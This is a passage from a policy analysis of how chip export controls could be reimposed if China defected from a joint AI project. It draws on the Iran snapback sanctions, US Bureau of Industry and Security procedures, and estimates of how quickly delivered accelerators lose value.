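Exports did not fall in the first weeks. TankerTrackers.com, a firm that follows oil shipments, put them at 2.3 million barrels a day in October 2025, a seven-year high. The Maritime Executive's *Despite U.S. Sanctions, Iran's Oil Exports Hit Record Levels* also cites a lower estimate of 2.1 million, about the same as in September. But the oil was becoming harder to sell. By late November, tankers held about 52 million barrels of unsold Iranian crude at sea, nearly double the amount a month earlier, according to Bloomberg's *Iranian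 Oil Held at Sea Hits Most Since ‘23* (2025). Iran's discount on its light crude grew from about $6 a barrel in September to more than $8 for December delivery.

Iran's revenue loss was modest. FDD (2025) estimated Iran's crude revenue at $3.5–3.7 billion in October and $3.2–3.4 billion in November, a fall of about 8%, partly because November is a day shorter. At November's volume of 1.83 million barrels a day, an extra discount of $2 a barrel would cost Iran about $110 million a month, or roughly 3% of its crude revenue.

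Even that may overstate snapback's effect. Iran International (2025) links the wider discounts to new American, British and European sanctions on Chinese refiners, ports and shipping firms, and notes that many independent Chinese refiners had run out of import quotas. By February 2026 exports were back at about 2.2 million barrels a day.

American sanctions had already had most of the effect that sanctions could have. After 2018 they cut Iran's oil exports to about 400,000 barrels a day by 2020, but the trade recovered as Iran learned to disguise its cargoes and small Chinese refiners replaced the state-owned companies that had stopped buying. By the time UN sanctions returned, the market had been adapting for seven years. The effect of sanctions on Iranian oil had weakened over time, whereas the effect of halting chip exports would grow.

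Sales fell much further in 2026, but because of war and a naval blockade rather than the restored UN sanctions. War broke out again on 28 February, and exports dropped to about 1.1 million barrels a day in March. After an interim peace deal in June, the United States allowed Iran to sell oil under a temporary waiver. It revoked the waiver on 7 July, when Iran attacked three tankers, and resumed a naval blockade on 13 July. *Is China learning to live without Iranian oil?* (Gornall, 2026) reports that by September the blockade had cut the flow to China to about a third of its 2025 level of 1.4 million barrels a day.

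### Iran's response, and two ways to judge it

Iran suspended the Cairo arrangement after the sanctions returned, though President Masoud Pezeshkian said Iran would stay in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported in November that inspectors still have no access to the bombed sites more than a year later. They also have not seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025, and they cannot verify what has happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade.

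In September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years, citing its failure to cooperate with an investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites (ABC News, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, 2026). In November Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while Iran faced military threats.

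The procedure seems to have worked. Three governments sent a letter, and thirty days later the sanctions were legally back over the objections of two permanent members of the Security Council. Without the procedure, the UN restrictions would have lapsed for good in October 2025, and Russia or China would have vetoed any attempt to replace them. The threat also appears to have won concessions before the sanctions returned. Iran readmitted some inspectors two days before the letter and signed the Cairo agreement twelve days after it.

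One could equally say that the procedure failed, because it was meant to keep Iran within the limits and Iran did not return to them. Iran also withdrew the one concession it had made as soon as the sanctions came back. But 2025 was a poor test of whether snapback can deter. Iran had lost most of the deal's economic benefit when the United States left in 2018, so it had little relief left to protect and no reason to think that compliance would bring the benefit back. The bombing had also ended most inspections before the E3 acted, and nobody can separate its effect on Iran's later conduct from that of the sanctions.

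The case shows that a legal default can take effect despite political deadlock. The default cannot make the target comply, or make governments that reject the restored measures apply them.

### The comparison with chips

Sanctions relief for Iran consisted mainly of permission to trade, and most of its value arrived month by month. The United States could end the oil waiver in a day and give buyers ten more days to finish their purchases. Iran kept the money it had already earned, but it needed new sales to earn more.

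In Iran's case, the lasting stock was the nuclear capability it had agreed to limit. Iran had built its centrifuges and learned to enrich uranium before 2015. The deal reduced the equipment and material but did not erase the knowledge, and restored sanctions could not erase it either. Davenport (2025) judged in *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran* that Iran had the capacity and materials to resume enrichment even after the bombing.

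Under a chip deal, the relief from export controls would itself give China the equipment it needs to build advanced AI outside the project. It would be as if Western governments had rewarded Iran's cooperation with centrifuges. While the nuclear deal held, Iran's stock of dangerous equipment was smaller than before, and Iran would have needed longer to produce enough material for a bomb. A chip deal would instead increase China's stock of chips and shorten the time it would need to build advanced AI on its own.

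Copying the procedure would also let more chips into China. At the pace of approvals in early 2026, a thirty-day notice period would allow in about 145,000 more accelerators. If suppliers also honoured existing contracts for three months, as the European Union did, the total would approach 600,000. That is about a sixth of the 3.5 million that China might hold after two years of membership. Buyers would probably hurry as well. When Iran expected the American blockade to resume in July 2026, it shipped at least 10 million barrels of oil overnight, according to tracking data in AsiaOne's *Iran oil stuck at sea surges* (2026). A clause as strict as paragraph 14 would prevent most of the extra deliveries under existing contracts, since it would not protect those that the restored controls prohibit.

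Chip controls are in one respect easier to enforce than sanctions on Iranian oil, which depend on buyers complying when the main buyer rejects them. Advanced chips come from a few sellers in the United States and allied countries, whose governments would be restoring the controls. Chinese and Russian refusal to recognise the decision would therefore matter much less, although smugglers could still move some chips.

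A UN version of snapback is unlikely because China has a veto on the Security Council. Once in force, a procedure like paragraph 11 would bind even China, because restrictions would return unless the Council passed a resolution to stop them, and a veto can only block a resolution. But China would first have to let the Council adopt the procedure, as it did for Iran in 2015, and this time it would be giving up its power to protect itself. It could point out that, under paragraph 27 of Resolution 2231, the Iran deal sets no precedent for any other state. It could also veto the monitoring later, as it did in September 2026.

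The suppliers do not need the UN, because chip controls rest on national law. But without the UN, they would lose the single vote that restored sanctions on Iran for every country at once, and each government would have to reimpose its own controls.

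## How fast US law can reimpose chip controls

US law would let the United States reimpose its own chip controls quickly. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can stop a company's chip exports the day it decides to, and can put an industry-wide rule into effect within a week. Since 2022 it has imposed several controls overnight, but it has also discussed others for years before issuing them and dropped some within weeks.

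### The legal powers

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) authorises BIS to require licences and to keep lists of controlled goods and restricted buyers. The act has no expiry date, so BIS would not need new powers from Congress to restore a control it had relaxed.

Most American agencies have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and then publish the final version at least thirty days before it takes effect. This often takes more than a year. Section 1762 of ECRA exempts export controls from all of these steps, as BIS noted in a rule in the Federal Register (2025).

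The same section bars the usual lawsuit, in which a company asks a court to strike down a rule as arbitrary or badly reasoned. A company can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers, but such claims rarely succeed. In 2022 a federal appeals court refused to suspend BIS's restrictions on Changji Esquel, a textile company in Xinjiang, because the company could not show that BIS had clearly exceeded its powers under the act. A chipmaker that wanted to delay reimposition would probably do better to lobby the White House than to sue.

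BIS can choose among several instruments:

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Usual time from decision to effect |
|---|---|---|
| Is-informed letter | The company that receives it | Same day |
| Revocation or suspension of a licence | The licence holder | Same day |
| Entity List addition | Anyone supplying the named buyer | Days to weeks |
| Interim final rule | All exporters | Days, or months if BIS allows a transition |
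| Statute (Congress only) | Everyone, including BIS | A year or more, if it passes |

### Letters and revoked licences

BIS can require a licence for a particular export by sending the company an is-informed letter. An official can give the notice by telephone if a written one follows within two working days. BIS does not have to publish the letter, and a competitor that has not received one may keep selling.

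BIS used such a letter against the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the October 2023 limits. On 9 April 2025 it told Nvidia that sales to China now required a licence, and five days later it said the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for chips and components it could no longer use. In July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences, and BIS began issuing them in August. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the change to trade talks with China.

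The restrictions on chip design software were even shorter-lived. In late May 2025 BIS sent letters to the three leading suppliers, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, restricting their sales to China. It withdrew the restrictions on 2 July, five to six weeks later, as part of a trade truce.

Letters can also make a rule's requirements apply early. The October 2023 controls were due to take effect on 17 November, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia that the licence requirement applied to its data-centre chips immediately. Chinese buyers therefore lost most of the time they could have used to stock up.

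If exports already require a licence, the EAR allow BIS to revise, suspend or revoke it without notice. On 7 May 2024 BIS revoked, with immediate effect, licences that had let Intel and Qualcomm sell chips to Huawei, the Chinese electronics company. Huawei had released a laptop with a new Intel processor the month before, and Republicans in Congress had complained.

BIS could also revoke the licences for the H200 sales approved in 2026. Very few of the approved chips had shipped by May, so revoking the licences then would have stopped nearly all the shipments. If the US instead abolished the licence requirement for China as part of a joint AI project, BIS would have no licences to revoke and would have to write a new rule or send letters to every supplier.

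These cases are good evidence that US law allows controls to be imposed quickly, but weaker evidence that Washington would keep them in place. The H20 and design-software restrictions show that Washington will impose a costly control without warning and then trade it away within weeks or months. If the Chinese government expected the same after a defection, it might decide to wait out the restrictions and bargain.

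### The Entity List

The Entity List names foreign companies and institutions that suppliers may not sell controlled goods to without a licence. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. In December 2024 BIS added 140 entities in a single rule, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024).

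Listing suits cases where one laboratory breaks the project's rules and the Chinese government denies involvement. It works less well against a whole country, because a listed company can buy through a subsidiary with a different name. BIS tried to prevent this in September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule, which automatically extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed ones.

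### The remote-access rule of November 2026

An interim final rule takes effect before the public has commented on it, and it binds every exporter. The most recent large one, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), deals with Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. BIS filed it on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. In early 2026, BIS approved sales of about 4,800 accelerators a day. At that rate, a three-day gap would let about 14,500 more chips reach China, although buyers would try to get more in before the rule took effect.

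The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Significant means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure used in the January rule, or about 760 H200s. Data centres that pool their resources count as one, so splitting the chips between them does not avoid the requirement. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, are exempt.

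BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned companies there are exempt if the supplier reports the transaction.

The rule has two transition periods. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a 30-day savings clause, which lets qualifying shipments already on their way finish under the old rules. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. The public may comment until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect.

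BIS can give exporters far more time to comply. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have set up worldwide licensing for AI chips, took effect at once but gave exporters until 15 May to comply. Goods shipped before then could arrive as late as 16 June, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. If a restored ban on chips for China had a grace period that long, buyers would have ample time to stock up.

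The three days in November came about three years after BIS asked for comments on Chinese access to cloud computing, in October 2023. Part of the difficulty was legal, because BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule mostly works around that position by regulating the delivery of chips to the data centre.

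BIS was also slow to issue the licence requirement for Malaysia and Thailand, which came sixteen months after Bloomberg Law's *US Plans AI Chip Curbs on Malaysia, Thailand Over China Concerns* (2025) reported a draft in July 2025. In March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a separate draft that would have required American approval for AI chip exports to any country, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

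BIS issued its rule on remote access to AI technology within days of a scandal over the suspected diversion of Nvidia chips. According to its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that Commerce was late in restricting sales to Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of the affair. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

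The same motive would be stronger inside a joint AI project, because officials who suspected a Chinese violation would have to weigh a chip ban against the project's survival as well as good relations with Beijing. In the earlier example, a six-month lag eliminated all the effect the controls would have had in the first six months. The legal procedure would account for only a few days of such a lag.

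### A snapback that BIS postponed

The Affiliates Rule came closer than any of these to a snapback. BIS published it on 30 September 2025 and suspended it from 10 November 2025, as part of a truce in which China suspended some of its mineral export controls. The suspension was to run until 9 November 2026, "absent a future extension".

When BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule, it also scheduled the rule's return. The first phase of the suspension removed the rule's changes from the EAR, and the second was set to restore them indefinitely on 10 November 2026. The notice contained twelve amendments with that later date, each restoring part of the removed text, so the restrictions would return after a year unless BIS acted to stop them.

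On 5 November 2026, four days before the suspension was to end, BIS filed *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which moved the end date to 10 January 2027. The notice is a few pages of mostly standard legal text and includes no reason for the decision. BIS did not have to invite comments, consult Congress or show that China had done anything in return. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) presented the extension as giving the truce more time. Later in November, China extended its own suspension to 27 January, according to Wang's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

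The snapback's purpose was to keep pressure on China while the truce lasted. The truce was still holding in November, so it would be wrong to conclude that the snapback failed. If China had cut off mineral exports, BIS might well have let the restrictions return. The extension also kept pressure on China because it was for two months instead of another year.

But the case shows that an automatic default is a weak constraint when the agency that granted the relief can extend it alone. BIS needed only a short notice signed by one official to stop this snapback, whereas stopping the one on Iran would have taken a Security Council resolution. To constrain an American government that preferred to keep selling, a chip snapback would have to be harder to stop, for example by requiring the consent of several project members.

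Relying on a fixed date is also a slow way to respond to a violation. If China had broken the truce in December 2025, the controls would not have returned automatically for eleven months. BIS could have ended the suspension early, but only through ordinary reimposition. If relief expired every six months, a violation at a random time would come an average of three months before the next deadline.

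Even a control reimposed on time may go unenforced. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but it did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026. For those eighteen months, the requirements stayed in the regulations while companies ignored most of them with official approval.

### Whether Congress could bind a president

Congress could pass a statute that takes the decision away from BIS, but it legislates slowly. On 12 January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power over foreigners' use of American chips through the cloud, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. BIS issued its own rule ten months later, before the bill had become law. Congress would therefore have to legislate before China joined a project,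 since a bill introduced after a violation would probably come too late.

Even if a law required the president to restore chip controls when China broke the project's rules, someone would still have to decide that China had broken them. A 2017 law required sanctions on buyers of major Russian weapons, but only after the president determined that a buyer had made a significant purchase. Turkey received Russian air-defence missiles in July 2019, but the Trump administration did not impose the sanctions until December 2020.

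Congress could instead write a date into the law, so that no one has to make a determination first. It did this with TikTok, whose Chinese owner had to sell the American business by 19 January 2025 or have the app banned from American app stores. The Supreme Court upheld the law, but Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce it and kept extending that order for about a year while the parties arranged a sale. Courts seldom order the government to enforce a law, and it is hard to see who could sue over chips that Nvidia was willing to sell.

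Chipmakers might be more cautious than the app stores were. A company that shipped chips illegally would be relying on one president's promise not to enforce the ban, and a later administration could still prosecute it. So a statutory ban would probably stop some sales even if the president disliked it.

The more promising approach is to make the relief depend on the president regularly certifying that China is complying. Congress tried a weak version of this with the Iran deal. When Trump declined to certify the deal in October 2017, the only consequence was a sixty-day period in which Congress could restore sanctions under a faster procedure. Congress let the period pass, and the sanctions stayed off. A stronger law would cancel BIS's power to license chips for China as soon as a certification lapsed. The controls would then return if the president did nothing, but a president determined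 to keep the relief could still certify compliance despite evidence to the contrary.

Some senators want Congress itself to review chip licences for China. Since a Supreme Court decision in 1983, Congress has been able to overturn an executive decision only by passing a measure that the president may veto, so blocking a licence he supported would take two-thirds of both houses. Congress could avoid this with a law that requires its approval before any licence takes effect, but the president would have to sign that law or Congress would have to override his veto. Such a law would also give China good reason to doubt that relief from the controls would last.

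### Japan and the Netherlands

These American procedures set no deadline for Japan or the Netherlands, which license their toolmakers' exports under their own laws. After the American rules of October 2022, Japan's comparable controls took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch ones in September, about nine and eleven months later. A second round could be faster because both governments now have controls to restore, and the Dutch have already shown they can revoke a licence, as they partly did with one held by ASML, the lithography company, at the end of 2023. But each government would first have to agree that China had defected. In *Kevin Wolf Testimony*, Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, argues that allies will impose new kinds of controls only if they believe their own security requires it, and that they need broader legal powers to do so. Washington has offered inducements, including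 exemptions in the rules of December 2024 for countries whose controls matched the American ones, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. BIS could withdraw those exemptions quickly, but doing so would threaten fellow members of the project when it most needed their help.

### What the law cannot reach

Revoking a licence does not make earlier deliveries unlawful or oblige the buyer to return the chips, and the supplier keeps the payment for them. If a Chinese company has paid for chips that are still in Taiwan, its contract with the supplier determines who bears the loss.

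The EAR continue to apply to a chip after it is delivered abroad, and they define a transfer within a country to include a change in the chip's user or use. The November rule relies on this. If a data centre in Malaysia imports chips for local customers and later starts renting a significant share of them to Chinese companies, its owner needs a new licence, even if that owner had no part in the original export.

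A chip deal could use the same idea by licensing accelerators only for declared purposes. A Chinese laboratory that moved them to a secret training run would then be violating American law as well as the project's rules. This could help settle what counts as a violation, but enforcement would be difficult because BIS has no power to shut down machines in a data centre in China. It can fine a company, put it on the Entity List or refuse it future exports.

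Existing data centres that serve Chinese customers without a licence after 90 days "face future export restrictions". That penalty gives a Malaysian operator that hopes to buy Nvidia's next chips good reason to comply, but after reimposition it would give a Chinese operator much less reason, because the Chinese operator would already have lost access to those chips.

BIS has also tried to apply its controls to past conduct. Morrison Foerster's lawyers object that the November rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legality of data centres that served Chinese companies before the rule existed. China would have to consider whether Washington might later reinterpret the terms of chip sales to a joint project. That could expose the buyers' foreign branches and suppliers to penalties, but the chips already in China would keep working.

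## Accelerators already delivered and how fast they lose value

Chips delivered before controls are reimposed would lose value to China in three ways. Some would break down, and the rest would fall further behind newer models each year and make up a smaller share of the world's computing power. Only the breakdowns would reduce how much China can compute, and they are probably the slowest of the three.

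### Breakdowns

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) has some of the best public figures on accelerator failures. During 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults stopped the run 419 times, and roughly 200 of those faults were in an accelerator or its memory. If each of the 200 had destroyed a different chip, Meta would have been losing about 8% of its chips a year. The true loss was probably much lower, because a restart or a repair clears many faults. Even at 8% a year with no repairs, 78% of the chips would still work after three years.

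China would have to maintain the accelerators without the manufacturer's help. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* points out that Nvidia would not service clusters of smuggled chips, and that nobody knows how well other engineers can fix them. But Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in Shenzhen were already repairing banned Nvidia chips, and that one could handle up to 500 a month.

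### Cost beside newer chips

*Trends in AI* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that since 2023 a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year, after inflation. At that rate, matching the computing power of a $25,000 accelerator would cost about $17,000 a year later, $11,000 after two years and $7,600 after three.

Rental prices fell faster than that at first. In 2023 some cloud companies charged about $8 an hour for an H100, and by late 2024 customers could rent one for about $2. Prices then held up better than many people expected. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, said in November 2025 that a customer had renewed a contract for about 10,000 H100s at a price within 5% of the original. One reason may be a general shortage. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens, the word fragments that AI models read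 and write, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

The large American cloud companies spread the cost of a server over five or six years in their accounts. Amazon shortened the period for some of its servers from six years to five in 2025, citing the pace of AI development. The investor Michael Burry has argued that two or three years would be more realistic for AI chips.

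All these figures apply to owners who can buy the replacement. After reimposition, a Chinese company could replace an old chip only with a Chinese-made one, if at all. It has already paid for the old chip, so the main remaining cost is electricity. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, or perhaps 1,300 with its share of the server and cooling. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, that costs about 10 cents an hour. In a September 2025 paper, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek valued an hour on an H800, a 2023 chip, at $2. Chinese companies would therefore have good reason to run old accelerators until they broke, and a ban on new ones would raise the value of those they had.

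### China's stock of accelerators

ChinaTalk added up every route by which Chinese companies obtain computing power. Its figures leave out the H200 and MI325X chips licensed in 2026.

| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips bought legally abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.35 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
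| Chips rented in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk estimate, calculated backwards from the computing needs of Chinese models, gives nearly the same total. Neither estimate is precise. The table includes chips that have burned out and assumes Chinese chips run at their rated speeds. The smuggling estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after prosecutors described a plot to sell China $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips.

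Only the chips in the first three rows are in China, and they total about 1.8 million H100-equivalents. Foreign companies own the rented chips and could cut off their Chinese customers, so these chips are the only large part of China's supply that reimposed controls could remove at once.

The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the chips in China were about 9% of the total. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives a similar figure, about 10%, for the share that has landed in China since 2022. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives a lower figure, just over 5%, because it leaves out smuggled chips and counts only those from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei.

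### If all the approved chips had arrived

If China had received all of the roughly 880,000 accelerators that BIS approved in early 2026, the total would be about 980,000 H100-equivalents. This assumes that the 300,000 AMD chips EconoTimes lists among the approvals were all MI325Xs, which count as about 1.32 H100-equivalents each, and that the rest were H200s, which count as one each.

The approved chips would have increased the computing power inside China by 54%. They could also have replaced nearly all of the 1,026,000 H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent abroad if foreign data centres had cut those companies off.

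Actual deliveries were far smaller. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to October, which would be about 90,000 to 120,000 chips if an H200 sold for between $20,000 and $27,000. AMD might not have been able to deliver its share. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 AMD had sold MI325Xs with the computing power of only 97,000 H200s. On that estimate, the rule's volume cap, half of American purchases, would have allowed China the equivalent of about 40,000 H200s.

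The projection below shows how the share of world computing power would change if imports then stopped. It rests on these assumptions:

- All the approved chips arrive at the start of 2026, and China imports nothing afterwards, legally or by smuggling.
- China starts with 1.8 million H100-equivalents of its own, for a total of 2.8 million. Rented chips do not count.
- No chips break down.
- The world starts with 20 million H100-equivalents, and its stock grows 2.6-fold a year, the latest annual rate given by Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*.
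- Chinese factories make no accelerators, except in the third row, where they add 390,000 H100-equivalents a year. That is the CNAS estimate for 2026, held constant.

| Share of world computing power | At the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved chips alone | 4.9% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| All chips in China | 14% | 5.4% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| All chips in China, with domestic output | 14% | 6.1% | 2.6% | 1.1% |
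| All chips in China, if the world's stock only doubles each year | 14% | 7.0% | 3.5% | 1.7% |

The last row allows for slower growth. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) found that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with Epoch AI's figure of roughly sixfold in 2023. Some signs point to a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. Breakdowns matter much less than the growth rate. Losing 8% of the chips each year would lower China's share after two years from 2.1% to 1.8%.

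The computing capacity of a fixed number of chips falls quickly relative to that of the largest data centres. In January 2026 CNAS calculated that the rule would let China buy the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s, twice the capacity of the world's largest data centre. By November the largest was Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and the same chips would have equalled about 60% of its capacity.

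Old chips may fall behind even faster at running AI agents. Li estimates that the world's capacity for that work grew 4.6-fold in a year, nearly twice as much as its raw computing power. But the H200 has more and faster memory than the H100, which helps here, so measuring it in H100-equivalents somewhat understates what it can do. The understatement is larger for the H20, which is far slower than the H100 at arithmetic but which ChinaTalk considers arguably better at serving models to users.

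### What old chips can still do

A falling share matters if the danger is that China wins a race. If the danger is that China secretly builds a system above a fixed level of capability, the number of chips matters more, and that number hardly falls.

Under Forethought's proposal, for example, members would need approval for any training run above 10^27 FLOP. If 980,000 H100-equivalents ran at 40% of their rated speed on 16-bit numbers, they would reach that limit in about a month. A run on all of them is unlikely, since the chips would probably belong to many companies in different places. Tencent's 150,000 approved chips could reach the limit in less than six months, and could still do so three years later, if its engineers could combine Nvidia and AMD hardware in a single run.

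Better algorithms would make the same chips more useful. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued for two years, a fixed stock could do what had previously required eight times as many chips. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B achieves results comparable to those of xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Such gains would bring any fixed level of capability within reach of older hardware, but they would not help China catch up, because American laboratories would benefit from the same advances.

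Old accelerators are also useful for work other than training the largest models. They can run a finished model for customers, the armed forces or researchers who use it to write code, and they can produce training data. To produce the data, a model makes many attempts at mathematics or programming problems, a checker keeps the correct ones, and the laboratory trains the next model on them. Each attempt is a separate task, so a company can spread the work over machines in several data centres without fast links between them.

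China's experience suggests that accelerators remain useful for at least three or four years. High-Flyer, the investment fund behind DeepSeek, built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s in 2021. DeepSeek disclosed in its September 2025 *Nature* paper on R1 that it had used A100s for preparatory experiments, although it trained R1 itself on 512 H800s.

The H800 is the best guide to how fast the H100, which reached China mainly through smugglers, loses value there. The H800 does arithmetic as fast as the H100 but has slower connections to other chips. American rules ended its sale to China in October 2023. Fourteen months later, DeepSeek released its V3 model, which it had trained on 2,048 H800s. Another Chinese laboratory, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K2, also trained on H800s, in July 2025. Nearly two years after the ban, DeepSeek was still using H800s to serve its newest model to the public.

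These laboratories might have switched to better chips if they could have bought them, so the record shows how long accelerators stay in use under export controls, the relevant case here. The A100's share of China's computing power has also fallen, as expected. ChinaTalk estimates that China legally bought about 198,000 A100s and that they now provide only about 3% of the country's computing power.

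### Stockpiling before a cut-off

Chinese companies have tended to buy heavily when they expected a ban. In the year before the October 2023 rules, they bought about 121,000 A800s (a modified A100) and 116,000 H800s, together worth about 155,000 H100-equivalents. This was two and a half times the computing power of all the A100s they had bought in the previous two years. Some of the increase was ordinary growth in demand after ChatGPT appeared, but the *Financial Times* reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips partly because they feared new controls. About $1 billion of that was for roughly 100,000 A800s due in 2023, and the other $4 billion was for chips due in 2024, by which time the rules prohibited them.

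A sudden control can stop much of a stockpile from arriving, because companies can order chips in a week but factories need months to make them. The H20 is another example. *The Information* reported that Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of them in the quarter when BIS began to require licences, and said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion. By then, China had received about 1.5 million H20s, or 224,000 H100-equivalents, but probably not most of the $16 billion in orders.

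High-bandwidth memory was easier to stockpile. Chinese buyers had expected controls on it for months before BIS announced them on 2 December 2024, and exporters then had until the end of the month to comply. In August 2024, Reuters reported that Huawei and Baidu were among the companies stockpiling Samsung's memory. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, later estimated that China had accumulated about 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators. At the rated speeds that ChinaTalk uses, that many 910Cs would equal about 1.2 million H100s, more than all the chips BIS approved in early 2026.

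Huawei also needed processors to go with the memory. According to CNAS, researchers found in late 2024 that Huawei had probably obtained nearly three million processors from TSMC by using another company, Sophgo, as a front.

A stockpile of components runs down as factories use it. By early 2026, SemiAnalysis expected a memory shortage to limit Huawei to about 300,000 910Cs that year, which suggests that China had used most of its stockpiled memory. The stockpile had delayed the shortage by perhaps two years. A stockpile of finished accelerators lasts longer because running them does not consume them.

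### Whether chips are the safest thing to sell

If a joint AI project has to offer China something, accelerators look like a fairly safe choice. An accelerator can't produce more chips each year as a factory can, and its share of world computing capacity falls quickly. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, called the H200 shipments "a rounding error" compared with the size of the market, according to Inquisitr. CNAS, which opposed the sales, accepts that America's lead in computing power would grow if exports to China stayed fixed while American capacity tripled each year. It thinks this would "mitigate but not eliminate" the harm.

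The opposing view is that the next year or two could decide the contest. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that democracies have only "a narrow window to pull ahead". If so, the help the chips give China while they are still new matters most. On Gan's assumption that research speed rises with the square root of computing power, 54% more computing power would make Chinese AI research about 24% faster. Over eighteen months, China would gain about four extra months of research, which reimposing controls could not undo.

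A short boost from imported chips could also have lasting effects. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) suggests that imported H200s may serve China as a "temporary bridge" while its own production grows. It also reports that Beijing has tied some import approvals to purchases of Chinese chips. If Chinese production grows enough before the H200s become obsolete, they will have served that purpose.

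The argument that delivered chips lose value as they age also depends on everyone else continuing to add new ones. A joint AI project might change that if governments controlled the supply of new chips, as in Plan A. If the world's stock grew by only 20% a year, the chips already in China would fall from 14% of it to about 10% in two years, instead of to 2%. The more an agreement slowed the buildup, the longer the delivered chips would keep their value to a country that left it.

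The age of the chips matters too. The H200 was a generation behind when Washington approved its export to China, whereas Forethought's draft would give members a right to frontier chips, which would take longer to fall behind. Selling only older models would reduce the risk, but they might not be enough to persuade a country to join if it had other suppliers or a growing chip industry of its own.

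Because accelerators lose value as they age, they are, on balance, a safer concession than chipmaking equipment if the contest lasts five or ten years. Over one or two years, the equipment is probably safer, because a new factory takes years to build and equip, while a delivered accelerator can be training a model within weeks.

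## Chipmaking equipment, know-how and China's own production

A ban on chip exports does not stop a Chinese factory already running on foreign tools from making accelerators. Its engineers keep what they have learned about running the tools, and lithography machines often last twenty years or more. ASML has said that over 90% of the lithography machines it sold in the past three decades are still in use.

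### One shipment of chips and one of tools

Suppose China receives 150,000 H200s, about as many accelerators as BIS approved for Tencent. Suppose SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, also receives enough tools to process 1,000 more silicon wafers a month.

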